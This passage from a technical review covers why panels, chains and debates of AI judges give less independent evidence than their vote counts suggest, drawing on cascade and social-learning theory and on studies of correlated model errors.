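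Averaging removes only the answers' deviations from the model's own mistaken estimate. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered around the true value instead, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The answers to any given question were independent, as the defender of panels says, but the extra 29 barely improved accuracy. Different models shared errors too, with a correlation of 0.59 between single answers. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this. The models were small (3 to 72 billion parameters) and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

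Even if difficult items explain why the judges' errors are correlated, their agreement still gives an observer weaker evidence than it would if their errors were independent, as in the earlier example of easy and hard cases. The explanation matters more to a designer. Replacing the judges won't help if an item would mislead any judge, but a judge with a different background might help if the cause is shared training.

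Kohli's data suggest that both causes are at work. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. But human disagreement measures how hard an item is for people, and language models may find other items hard. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, which makes the labels independent of one another once the item is fixed. The ten labels still amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because people make more errors on some items than on others. By the formula, this implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, which is between a fifth and a half of the correlation among the models on the same datasets. A fair standard for the nine models is therefore about four to six effective votes rather than nine, and they reached a little over two.

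*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had a mean correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because two ideal forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will make identical errors whether or not it happens. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, provided that the human studies measured error in the same way.

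### Contested labels

Another objection is that some of the shared "errors" are reasonable answers to disputed items. If 51 people out of 100 choose "contradiction" and 49 choose "neutral", nine judges who all choose "neutral" are counted as making nine correlated errors, although their answer is reasonable. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement. On 22, fewer than half of the people chose the label counted as correct.

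Contested items cannot explain the whole effect. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found 2.67 effective votes, more than on the full set but still far from nine. On RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a poll, the figure was 1.99.

Li and colleagues compared their 32 judges with the full distribution of human answers instead of the majority label. The panel reproduced that distribution as accurately as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A second measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human distribution were, gave 4.2 to 6.5 effective votes. By either measure, most of the 32 judges added very little. The effective number of votes still depends on what the panel is used to estimate, and majority labels make panels look somewhat more redundant than they are.

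The objection is stronger for the rubric judges. Where several people had rated each item, they disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Some of the repeated "errors" may therefore be sensible readings of an incomplete rubric. They would still mislead a user who wants to know what those raters would have said, but the remedy may be a better rubric rather than a different judge.

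### Tasks with checkable answers

Language inference depends on fine shades of meaning, so its results might not carry over to tasks with definite answers. But software engineers encountered shared errors decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of fault caused most of these joint failures. Hatton later found that using several versions could still be worthwhile.

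*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve language models and 224 programming problems, using tests to decide whether each program was correct. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The models wrote programs rather than judging them, but the result shows that shared errors persist even when the correct answer is beyond dispute.

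Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at mathematics problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65% to 87% of the model's wrong responses on the MATH benchmark, but 20% to 63% on AIME, a harder competition. Mistakes on AIME were therefore more scattered, which made a wrong consensus easier to recognise.

The best counterexample is *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon in which seven models checked product information, each with three different prompts. The judges decided whether a listing supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it, or left it open. The 21 combinations of model and prompt had a mean error correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority verdict was more accurate than any single combination. An expert audit found no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts and 12 in 300 divided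 ones.

Kohli's panel had almost the same error correlation on MNLI, and about one in eleven of its unanimous verdicts was wrong. The two results are compatible because the correlation measures how much the members' errors overlap, not how many errors they make. A panel with 2.6 effective votes can be very reliable if its members rarely err and seldom all err on the same item. The effective number of votes is therefore not enough to decide how far to trust a unanimous verdict. An audit of unanimous verdicts measures their reliability more directly.

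Amazon's figure of 95% for the panel's overall accuracy is inflated by circularity. Experts reviewed every label that the panel disputed, but most of the others became final because the panel agreed with them. The audit avoids most of this problem, though finding no errors in 100 verdicts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

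## The case against judging in sequence

Shared errors limit a panel even when no judge sees another's verdict. A chain, in which each judge sees every earlier verdict, adds a second problem. Judges who each make the best use of the earlier verdicts may stop contributing evidence of their own almost at once. Two economics papers from 1992 explain how a chain can therefore do worse than a private panel, even though its later judges have more information than its earlier ones.

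In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Prior knowledge slightly favours restaurant A, by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private signal, equally reliable for everyone, and sees where the earlier diners went. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, leaving only the prior knowledge, so the second person also picks A. Since the second person would have picked A whatever their signal, the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. The same is true of everyone after them, so all 100 choose A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

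Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reached the same idea independently and called it a cascade. One of their examples is peer review. A referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper has a reason to lean towards rejection, and a third referee who learns of two rejections has a stronger reason.

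### Judge by judge

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong, and each judge's private signal is right 70% of the time. The signals are conditionally independent. Each judge sees all the earlier verdicts and gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the judge follows its own signal, as in Banerjee's model.

1. The first judge has only its own signal, so its verdict reveals that signal. Say it approves.
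2. The second judge approves if its signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the two signals cancel and it follows its own. Its verdict therefore reveals its signal too. Say it also approves.
3. The third judge starts from odds of 49 to 9 that the answer is correct. A signal against the answer cuts these to 7 to 3, which still favours approval. The third judge therefore approves whatever it finds.
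4. The fourth judge knows this, learns nothing from the third verdict, and is in exactly the third judge's position. So is every later judge.

If the first two judges disagree, their signals cancel and the third judge is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins as soon as one verdict leads by two.

Two successive judges are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A split only postpones the outcome, so the cascade that eventually forms is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. The majority of nine private judges is wrong about 10% of the time. Making the chain longer barely helps, because 97% of chains are in a cascade by the time eight judges have voted. Even an endless chain reaches the right verdict only 84.5% of the time, about as often as the majority of five private judges.

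The two methods differ much more in how much weight a unanimous verdict deserves. If the first two judges start a cascade and seven more follow, the nine approvals multiply the odds by only (7/3)², or about 5.4, because each of the seven later approvals has a likelihood ratio of 1. An observer who started at even odds should be 84.5% confident. One who thought the nine had judged privately would multiply the odds by 2,050. Nine judges are also much more likely to be unanimous in sequence (58% of the time) than in private (4%).

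None of these judges is making a mistake. The third judge raises its chance of being right from 70% to 78% by watching the first two. But this leaves later judges worse off, because they would have learned something if the third judge had followed its own signal. Banerjee calls this effect the "herd externality".

The rule for ties affects how often the cascade is wrong. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' main example, an undecided judge tosses a coin, and the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time instead of 16%. A second judge that tosses a coin when its signal conflicts with the first verdict behaves exactly like the half-copying judge described at the start, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.3. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a little overconfidence would therefore help the group. A second judge that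 slightly overrates its own signal never tosses the coin, so later judges can infer its signal from its verdict.

These papers are about people, so applying their model to a chain of AI reviewers is an inference. The model also assumes that judges weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which language models partly departed from that rule. If the model does apply to AI reviewers, instructing them to trust their own reading in close cases should make the chain more accurate.

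### Who goes first

In the 1992 peer-review example, only a cascade of rejections can form, because an acceptance ends the process. Many software pipelines would have the opposite bias. If any rejection stops the process, later reviewers see only approvals. In the worked model, the third and later reviewers would approve everything, so the pipeline would let through 9% of wrong answers with either two reviewers or nine.

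Putting a slightly better judge first makes the chain less accurate. Suppose the first judge is right 71% of the time and the others 70%. The second judge defers to the first even when its own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after it. The whole chain is then right 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a long chain in which every judge is right 70% of the time. The same happens if all the judges see a public signal of 71% accuracy before they start. For AI reviewers, this suggests that a quality score placed at the top of the file could make their verdicts less accurate if it is only a little more reliable than a reviewer. A much more reliable score would be worth having, since the reviewers would at least be copying an accurate score.

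Putting the best judges last is an old remedy. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the Talmud, which says that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior. By the same logic, a developer with one strong model and several weak ones would put the strong model last, where it has the best chance of overturning a consensus among the weak ones. Cascades still tend to form quickly under this ordering unless each later judge knows more than all the earlier ones combined.

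Cascades are also fragile, because each rests on a lead of two signals, however many judges have joined it. One contrary public signal, no more accurate than a single judge, brings the odds back from 49:9 to 7:3, and the next judge's own signal matters again. For signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that a sequence of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. Scattering an average of ten public signals through the sequence raises this to 98%. In a long chain of AI reviewers, an occasional independent check whose result all later reviewers can see might improve accuracy in the same way.

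### Private evidence of unbounded strength

In the model so far, the strongest signal a judge could find had a ratio of 7/3. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, generalised the model and focused on this limit. Private signals are bounded if there is a limit to how strongly they can favour either side, and unbounded if a judge can, however rarely, find evidence of any strength in either direction.

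The review gives two examples in which a signal s lies between 0 and 1. In the first, the signal's probability density is ½ + s if the answer is correct and 3/2 − s if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 3. In the second, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so the ratio is s/(1 − s), which is 99 at s = 0.99 and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

Smith and Sørensen proved that a chain of judges can settle on the wrong verdict if private signals are bounded, but not if they are unbounded. If signals are bounded, earlier verdicts can eventually outweigh any evidence a judge could find, and from then on no judge has a reason to dissent. If they are unbounded, a judge with strong enough evidence can always dissent, however many earlier judges agreed. Later judges know that only strong evidence could have produced the dissent, so one dissent can change the verdicts that follow.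 Agreement also remains somewhat informative, because a judge who follows the others must not have found such evidence.

If two approvals start a cascade, and each later judge has an independent 10% chance of finding proof that a wrong answer is wrong, each later approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1/0.9. Seven of them multiply the odds by 2.1. This raises the combined factor for all nine approvals from 5.4 to about 11, still far below the 2,050 that nine independent approvals would give.

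For AI reviewers, a failing test or a calculation that doesn't add up could play this part. But such evidence often works in only one direction, since a failing test can prove that a program is wrong but no single passing test proves that it is right. The model would then predict that a long chain of reviewers eventually exposes a wrong approval, while a wrong rejection could last forever.

The theorem also concerns the long run, but real chains are short. According to the review, learning with unbounded signals can be extremely slow, and no data could distinguish very rare, very strong signals from signals that don't exist. The practical question is therefore how often a reviewer finds decisive evidence, not whether it ever could. Reviewers must also keep examining the case. If this takes even a little effort, judges in the model eventually stop, and the strength of the evidence they might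 have found no longer matters.

Judges with different aims create another difficulty. Smith and Sørensen show that their beliefs may then settle where nobody can learn anything decisive from the record, while their verdicts keep splitting indefinitely. A chain that mixes strict and lenient AI reviewers might show the same lasting disagreement, so continued dissent would not prove that the reviewers are still learning from earlier verdicts.

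### Grades, confidence and reasons

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how confident the judge was. After two approvals, a third judge is 93% confident that the answer is correct if its own signal favours the answer, and 70% confident if its signal goes against it. It approves in both cases, so the next judge can't tell which signal it had. If it reported the percentage instead, the next judge could work out the signal, and no cascade would form.

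Adding a few grades to the scale doesn't always help. The review considers judges who choose the available grade closest to their probability that the answer is correct. If signals are right 70% of the time and there are three grades (0, ½ and 1), the first judge's probability is either 0.7 or 0.3. Both are closest to ½, so the judge gives that grade whatever its signal, and everyone after it does the same. Adding a middle grade to a yes-or-no scale has removed all information about the judges' signals from their grades. With five grades, the first judge chooses 0.75 or 0.25 and reveals its signal, and the typical distance between the final grade and the truth falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 grades do no better than three.

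By inference, a chain of AI reviewers that answer "correct", "partly correct" or "wrong" could learn less than one that answers yes or no. Asking for probabilities should work better, provided that the reviewers vary them according to what they find. If a model writes 90% whenever it approves, the number gives no more information than a yes.

Banerjee's formal model shows why the way choices respond to evidence matters more than whether the scale is continuous. People in the model choose from a continuous range of options but still herd, because only the exact right option earns a reward. They have no reason to shift their choice slightly when their evidence shifts slightly. Chari and Kehoe (2002) defend the theory in *On the Robustness of Herds*, arguing that herds still form with continuous choices once people can decide when to act. This defence probably has little bearing on AI reviewers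 whose developer fixes the order in which they judge.

Showing judges the reasons behind earlier verdicts could solve the problem more completely. If every judge can see all the earlier private signals as well as the verdicts, the ninth judge has nine signals to work with and is as accurate as the majority of nine private judges. As the chain grows without limit, later judges become almost certain to be right. But passing on only the latest signal is not enough. In a version of the model described in the review, each judge sees its immediate predecessor's signal, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever. A chain of AI reviewers would therefore need to pass on every reviewer's findings, including those that counted against the verdict.

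### Which networks learn the truth

Designers can also change which judges see earlier verdicts. Banerjee proposed hiding all other choices from the first n people and letting everyone after them see the choices made before their own. He noted that destroying information in this limited way can benefit the group. In the worked example, if nine judges vote privately and a long chain of judges then votes after seeing those nine votes, the chain settles on the right verdict about 94% of the time, up from 84.5% without the private votes.

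*Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) gives general conditions under which judges deciding in sequence converge on the truth, meaning that the probability that the latest judge is right approaches 1 as the sequence grows. They cannot converge if some fixed, finite group is "excessively influential", which means that infinitely many later judges each have at least some fixed chance of seeing no verdicts from outside the group. If there is no such group and private signals can be arbitrarily strong in either direction, the judges always converge on the truth.

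The condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it holds even if each judge sees only the previous judge's verdict, or that of one earlier judge picked at random. It fails if everyone sees only the first ten verdicts, or if judges have a lasting chance of seeing none, since a judge who sees no verdicts can do no better than its own signal.

The proof starts with a judge that sees one earlier verdict. It could match its predecessor's accuracy by copying that verdict. With unbounded signals, it sometimes has evidence strong enough to overrule the verdict, so it can be more accurate than its predecessor. These small improvements add up along the sequence as long as judges keep seeing recent verdicts.

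With bounded signals, learning fails in most of the usual networks, including those where each judge sees every earlier verdict and those where each sees at most one. Acemoglu and colleagues found an exception, in which each judge has some chance of seeing no earlier verdicts and otherwise sees them all. If that chance shrinks to zero along the sequence, but slowly enough that isolated judges keep appearing, the judges learn the truth even from weak signals. A chance of 1/n for the nth judge is enough, which means that only seven or eight of the first thousand judges, on average, work alone.

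The isolated judges keep supplying fresh evidence that everyone else can use. The theorem requires their positions to be random, because judges at fixed isolated positions would remain only 70% accurate forever. This need not matter to a developer who cares about the chain's final verdict. The developer could, for example, hide the record from every fifth AI reviewer and tell the rest which ones these were, so that the others could give those verdicts full weight.

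*Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network* (2024) takes the network as fixed and looks for an order of decisions that lets its members learn the truth. A developer who cannot change what each reviewer sees, but can decide when each one votes, could also choose the order.

### The order and the tally

An observer who knows how a chain works can discount its cascade. In the worked model, the observer reads the verdicts in order and ignores any that come after one side leads by two. In this simple case, an observer who knows that every judge saw all the earlier verdicts can ignore the order and use only the difference between the two counts, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note. Any final lead of two or more has a factor of 5.4, whether the count is 6–3 or 9–0.

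An observer who has only the tally, and doesn't know who saw what, cannot make this correction. A count of 9–0 could be worth 2,050 or 5.4. The order becomes essential when some judges see the earlier verdicts and others don't. Suppose the first seven of nine judges form a chain and the last two vote privately. Here are two ways to reach a count of seven approvals to two rejections:

| Verdicts of the seven in the chain | Verdicts of the two private judges | Factor on the odds | Probability that the answer is correct |
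|---|---|---|---|
| Seven approvals | Two rejections | 1 | 50% |
| Approve, reject, reject, then four approvals | Two approvals | 29.6 | 97% |

In the first row, only two of the seven approvals carry information, and the private rejections cancel them. In the second row, the first four verdicts cancel out, the next two start a cascade, the seventh adds no information, and the two private approvals are fully informative. An observer who treated the 7–2 count as nine private votes would be 98.6% confident in both cases.

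The judges themselves face the same difficulty. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that judges know whose verdicts they are seeing, so they can give less weight to a verdict that everybody has already seen. They contrast this with an earlier model in which people see an unlabelled sample of past choices, and learning fails if some individuals appear in the samples too often. An AI reviewer told only "four approvals, one rejection" is in the position of the people in that earlier model. Giving it a log of who voted when, and what each reviewer could see, would bring it closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues assume.

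### When the judges already share errors

The case for hiding verdicts depends on the judges having independent evidence that would be lost if they followed one another. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, the majority of nine private judges is right only 75% of the time. Judges in a chain would again start following the leading verdict once it was ahead by two, and a long chain would be right 74.4% of the time. Nine approvals in a cascade started by the first two would multiply the odds that approval is correct by 2.9, compared with 3 for nine private approvals.

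Hiding the verdicts gains almost nothing here, because the later judges would mostly have made the same mistakes without seeing them. A judge that makes different mistakes would help more, but its position in the sequence matters. Suppose its errors are independent of the others' and it is right 70% of the time. If it came third, after two approvals, a signal against the answer would lower the odds that the answer is correct from 2.9 to only about 1.2. Those odds still favor the answer, so the judge would approve it too, and its independent evidence would be lost.

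## The case against repeated mutual observation

Judges in a chain vote once, so the early ones can't take the later verdicts into account. In many multi-agent systems, all the judges vote at once, see one another's verdicts and vote again, for several rounds. The first round of votes can still start a cascade, as the first two verdicts in a chain can, even though no judge has to go first and every judge can revise its verdict.

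### New evidence in every round

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2021) studies a favourable version of this arrangement. In each round, every member of a group receives a new private signal, gives the verdict most likely to be right, and then sees everyone else's verdict. The signals are conditionally independent, and the members reason by Bayes' rule and have no wish to conform. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, so the question is how much faster they learn by watching one another.

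Suppose that in each round, nine judges each receive a signal that is right 70% of the time. The answer they are judging is wrong, but they happen to approve it 6–3 in the first vote.

1. In round 1, each verdict reveals a signal, so everyone knows that approval leads by three signals.
2. In rounds 2 and 3, a judge has at most two new signals of its own, which cannot outweigh a lead of three. All nine approve whatever they find, so their verdicts reveal nothing.
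3. In round 4, a judge whose three new signals all went against the answer is evenly balanced. It follows its own signals and rejects. Each judge has a 34% chance of being in this position, compared with 3% if the answer were correct.
4. If nobody rejects in round 4, each judge infers that none of the other eight had three contrary signals. This is worth about 3.7 signals in favour of the answer and raises the lead to 6.7. No judge can now collect enough contrary evidence to reject before round 10.

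A lone rejection in round 4 would not help, because the eight judges who still approved would outweigh it in every judge's calculations, and the judge that rejected would go back to approving in round 5. At least two judges would have to reject to unsettle the wrong consensus, so it survives round 4 about 13% of the time.

Harel and colleagues work out what happens in the long run. They measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. Let m be the average amount of evidence for the truth that a member gains from its own signals in a round. To break a wrong consensus, a member needs private evidence above a threshold, which grows by some amount q per round. If q were high, most members would fall short of the threshold anyway, so their failure to dissent would say little and the threshold would not need to rise so fast. If q were low,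 the absence of dissent would be strong evidence and would push the threshold up. The two effects balance where

q = (n − 1) × λ*(q)

Here n is the number of members, and λ*(q) is the rate at which one member's chance of staying below the threshold shrinks when the consensus is wrong. As n grows, q rises but stays below m.

The probability that a wrong consensus lasts t rounds then falls roughly as e^(−rt), where r = qn/(n − 1). Every member is wrong while the consensus lasts, so no member's error rate can fall faster than this. Harel and colleagues prove that r is less than m for a group of any size. For normally distributed signals, their formula simplifies to 4n/(√n + 1)² times the speed at which one member would learn alone.

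| Members | Speed limit if they see only verdicts | Speed if they share their signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10,000 |

The limit is always below 4, so in the long run a group of any size whose members watch one another's verdicts learns more slowly than four members who share their signals. For yes-or-no signals that are right 70% of the time, the theorem gives almost the same limit, 3.9.

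If a wrong consensus lasts many rounds, every member's own signals almost certainly point strongly to the right answer. Each member still votes the wrong way because it takes the others' agreement as stronger evidence. In a chain, by contrast, a wrong herd usually includes members whose own signals support the wrong answer.

These results concern the speed of learning over many rounds, and a wrong consensus may be rare anyway. If each signal keeps its strength as the group grows, a very large group is almost certain to be right from the second round on. Harel and colleagues tested whether information is also lost early by dividing a fixed amount of evidence per round among more and more members. In a very large group, the first majority is right about 79% of the time, and everyone almost certainly follows it for the next few rounds. If the members pooled their signals, they would be right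 84% of the time after one round and 98% after four.

*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) extends the result from groups where everyone sees everyone else to any network in which information can travel from each member to every other, and to members who care about future rounds. A member can always imitate a neighbour, so all members learn at the same speed. If that speed were very high, the neighbours' verdicts would soon outweigh any signal a member could receive. Members would then ignore their own signals, and their verdicts would stop carrying new information, so learning cannot stay that fast. With signals that are right 90% of the time, 1,000 members who watch their neighbours learn no faster than ten who share all their signals, so at least 99% of the information is wasted.

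The limit also applies to less deferential judges. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) proves that at least one member must learn slowly, whatever rules the members follow, including rules that ignore Bayes' theorem. To be right nearly always, a member must go along with a correct consensus even when its own signals disagree, but its verdicts inform the others only if its signals can change them. Brandl also shows that members of a large group where everyone sees everyone can come close to the limit by following their own signals when those are decisive and otherwise following the previous round's most popular verdict. A developer could put this rule in a prompt, but no prompt could remove the limit while judges exchange only verdicts.

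AI judges fit this model if they gather new evidence in each round, for example by running another test. A judge that only rereads the same file probably gains much less. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a model's repeated answers mostly share the same error, which suggests that a judge rereading the file would often repeat its first mistake.

### One signal each

Repeated observation works much better if all the evidence arrives at the start. *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) describes a group in which each member receives one private signal and then repeatedly sees its neighbours' best guesses. As the group grows, the probability that everyone settles on the right answer approaches 1. This holds even when the signals have bounded strength, a case in which chains can fail.

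The proof requires observation to be mutual, so that if one member sees a neighbour's guess, the neighbour also sees theirs. It also requires the signals to vary smoothly in strength, so that no exact level of confidence has a positive probability. This second condition guarantees that the members eventually agree. In a large network, distant members reach their verdicts almost independently, so the members would share a mistake only if many nearly independent parts of the network went wrong in the same way.

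This result differs from that of *Rational Groupthink* because the group members receive different amounts of evidence. Here each member gets only one signal, so an early consensus has no later evidence to suppress. In *Rational Groupthink*, members get a new signal every round, and most of the later signals never affect a verdict. The two papers also measure success differently. Mossel and colleagues ask whether a growing group ends up right, while Harel and colleagues ask how quickly a group's remaining errors disappear.

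Suppose nine judges can all see one another's votes, and each has a single signal that is right 70% of the time. The first vote reveals all nine signals, and from the second round everyone backs the majority. The judges are right 90% of the time, exactly as often as the majority of a private panel, but their final vote is always 9–0. An observer who sees only that vote should multiply the odds that the verdict is right by about 9, the ratio of right majorities to wrong ones, whereas nine private approvals would justify multiplying them by 2,050. A developer who keeps the first-round votes can tell whether the judges were unanimous from the start or began split 5–4.

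Mossel and colleagues use the example of a "royal family" to show why observation has to be mutual. Five royals see one another, and the public sees all five. Members of the public also see their neighbours in a long line, but only one royal sees anyone in the public. If all five royals start out wrong and signals are weak, the public adopts their mistake and never corrects it. When each signal is right 55% of the time, all five royals start out wrong 1.8% of the time, however large the public is.

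### Averaging and influence

Members of these groups have to work out what each verdict reveals, given what everyone else has seen. This quickly becomes too complicated for people, and probably for language models. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a much simpler rule, in which each member replaces their opinion in every round with a weighted average of the opinions they see, including their own.

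Suppose three judges, A, B and C, each state a probability that an answer is correct. A gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and each of the others' opinions 0.1. B and C each give A's opinion a weight of 0.5 and their own 0.5. The answer is correct, but A starts at 30%, while B and C start at 80%.

| Round | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 43% | 47.5% |
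| 3 | 43.9% | 45.3% |
| Limit | 44.3% | 44.3% |

After two rounds, B and C have switched from confident approval to rejection, although neither has received any new information about the answer itself. A judge's influence is the weight of its starting opinion in the final consensus. This influence equals the sum of the weights that all the judges assign to that judge, each multiplied by the influence of the judge that assigns it. Solving these equations gives A an influence of 5/7, and B and C 1/7 each. The consensus is therefore (5 × 30% + 80% + 80%)/7, or 44.3%, compared with 63% for a plain average of the starting opinions.

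Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that such a group reaches the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. If the starting opinions have independent errors with the same variance v, the consensus has variance v × Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is member i's influence. Because the influences add up to 1, Σsᵢ² is no larger than the largest influence, so it shrinks to zero if the largest influence does. If one member keeps an influence of 5/7 as the group grows, its errors never average out. The effective number of votes is 1/Σsᵢ², which is 1.8 for the three judges in the example.

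Quick agreement is not evidence of a good network. Jackson and Golub (2020) note in a short version of the paper that whether a group converges to the truth is unrelated to how fast it approaches consensus. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, find that when everyone starts with equally good evidence, averaging uses it efficiently in balanced networks, where everyone sees, and is seen by, the same number of others. A panel in which all judges see one another and weigh all opinions equally meets this condition, but a panel organised around one lead reviewer does not.

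Balance doesn't prevent overconfidence, however. Rahimian and Jadbabaie also consider members who multiply their probabilities together every round, though this is the right way to pool independent evidence only once. Suppose three judges start with one signal each, two for the answer and one against, and each signal is right 70% of the time. After one round they all correctly hold odds of 7 to 3, or 70%. In the next round, each judge multiplies three copies of the same odds and gets 92.7%. A further round takes them to 99.95%, although the evidence still justifies only 70% and the increase comes from repeating the exchange.

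### Debate as a martingale

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, apply a similar analysis to multi-agent debate. They represent an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.7. After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it saw, including its own.

Let a be an agent's counts for the right answer, A its total counts, and p = a/A its belief in the right answer. If the agent sees N answers, of which c are right, then

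new belief = (a + c)/(A + N)

The expected value of c is the sum of the beliefs of the agents it saw. Now assume a symmetry condition, that these beliefs average out to the agent's own belief p. The expected value of c is then Np, and because a = pA,

expected new belief = (pA + pN)/(A + N) = p

In this model, debate moves individual beliefs up and down but leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. Pólya's urn is another example. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls drifts and then settles, but its expected value never changes.

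The condition holds if identical agents all see one another, if each agent sees only itself, or if identical agents form isolated groups. It can fail when agents are arranged in a ring or a line, where neighbours' beliefs diverge. If fully connected agents start with different beliefs but the same total counts, individual beliefs may move in a predictable direction, but the group's average belief is still a martingale.

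Seeing one another's answers can make a majority vote less reliable even when each agent's expected belief stays the same. Suppose nine agents each start with 7 counts for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. Their first answers are independent, so the majority is right 90% of the time. Each agent then adds the nine answers to its counts. If seven answers are right, everyone's belief in the right answer rises to 14/19, or 74%. If only four are right, it falls to 11/19, or 58%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, each agent is still right 70% of the time after the exchange, but a new majority vote is right only 88% of the time. The agents have all updated on the same first-round answers, so their errors are now correlated and don't cancel out as well.

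The theorem depends heavily on how the agents treat one another's answers. In the model, each answer adds one count whether it comes from an expert or a guesser, and the agents ignore any argument given with it. Ideal Bayesian judges who know that their colleagues are usually right would do better. In the one-signal example above, seeing the first vote raises each judge's chance of being right from 70% to 90%. So the martingale describes agents who merely move towards popular answers. Choi and colleagues also test ways of biasing the updates towards correct answers, which break the martingale.

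Their experiment supports the theorem only in part. They tracked the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds on seven benchmarks. On four, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its starting value. On the other three it fell, from 54% to 49% on arithmetic, from 77% to 73% on school mathematics and from 49% to 40% on formal logic. A single agent scored 81% on the arithmetic questions, far above the group's starting 54%, so the first exchange may have lowered accuracy before the first measurement.

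A more direct test by Choi and colleagues fits the case against repeated observation better. They repeated the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point, using formal logic questions and agents that saw only some of the others. Across six such comparisons, the change in average accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 points.

### Information in a closed debate

Models that think in counts leave out the content of the agents' messages. The bound from *The Reasoning Trap* also covers messages with reasons. As explained earlier, agents who only rework one another's messages cannot gain information about the evidence. If E is the evidence they receive and Oᵗ is everything they write in round t, then

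I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ)

The paper lists four assumptions: the agents share the same parameters, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the last round's messages and those parameters, and the procedure treats all agents alike. The ceiling depends mainly on the second and third. If the agents were different models, they would still face a ceiling, because none of them could recover evidence that the first messages left out.

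If the agents pass on only a vote among K possible answers, each vote carries at most log₂K bits about the evidence, or two bits for a four-option question. The paper's further claim that every merging of messages, such as a majority vote, loses information is too strong. If nine equally reliable judges vote privately, a tally keeps all the information their ballots held about whether the answer is correct, because it doesn't matter which judge cast which vote.

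Many debates don't meet the assumption that agents receive the evidence only once. The prompt that Choi and colleagues use repeats the whole question in every round. For a mathematics problem, the question contains all the evidence, so an agent can return to it and find a step that everyone missed. The bound better fits a panel of reviewers who read a long file once and then see only one another's summaries. Even there, it limits the reviewers' information about the file, not the quality of their reasoning. If the first messages contain the decisive facts, the reviewers can still draw the right conclusion from them in a later round.

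The paper's experiments measured how well the agents' written claims matched the evidence. On 300 scientific claims, one form of debate kept 88% of the accuracy of a single answer without debate, but the score for support from the evidence fell by 43%. With a majority vote, the support score fell to 1.7% of its original level, but this is weak evidence about debate because a bare vote contains almost no claims to match against the evidence. The 43% drop is more worrying for anyone who reads the debate to check the verdict.

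### Drift in groups of small models

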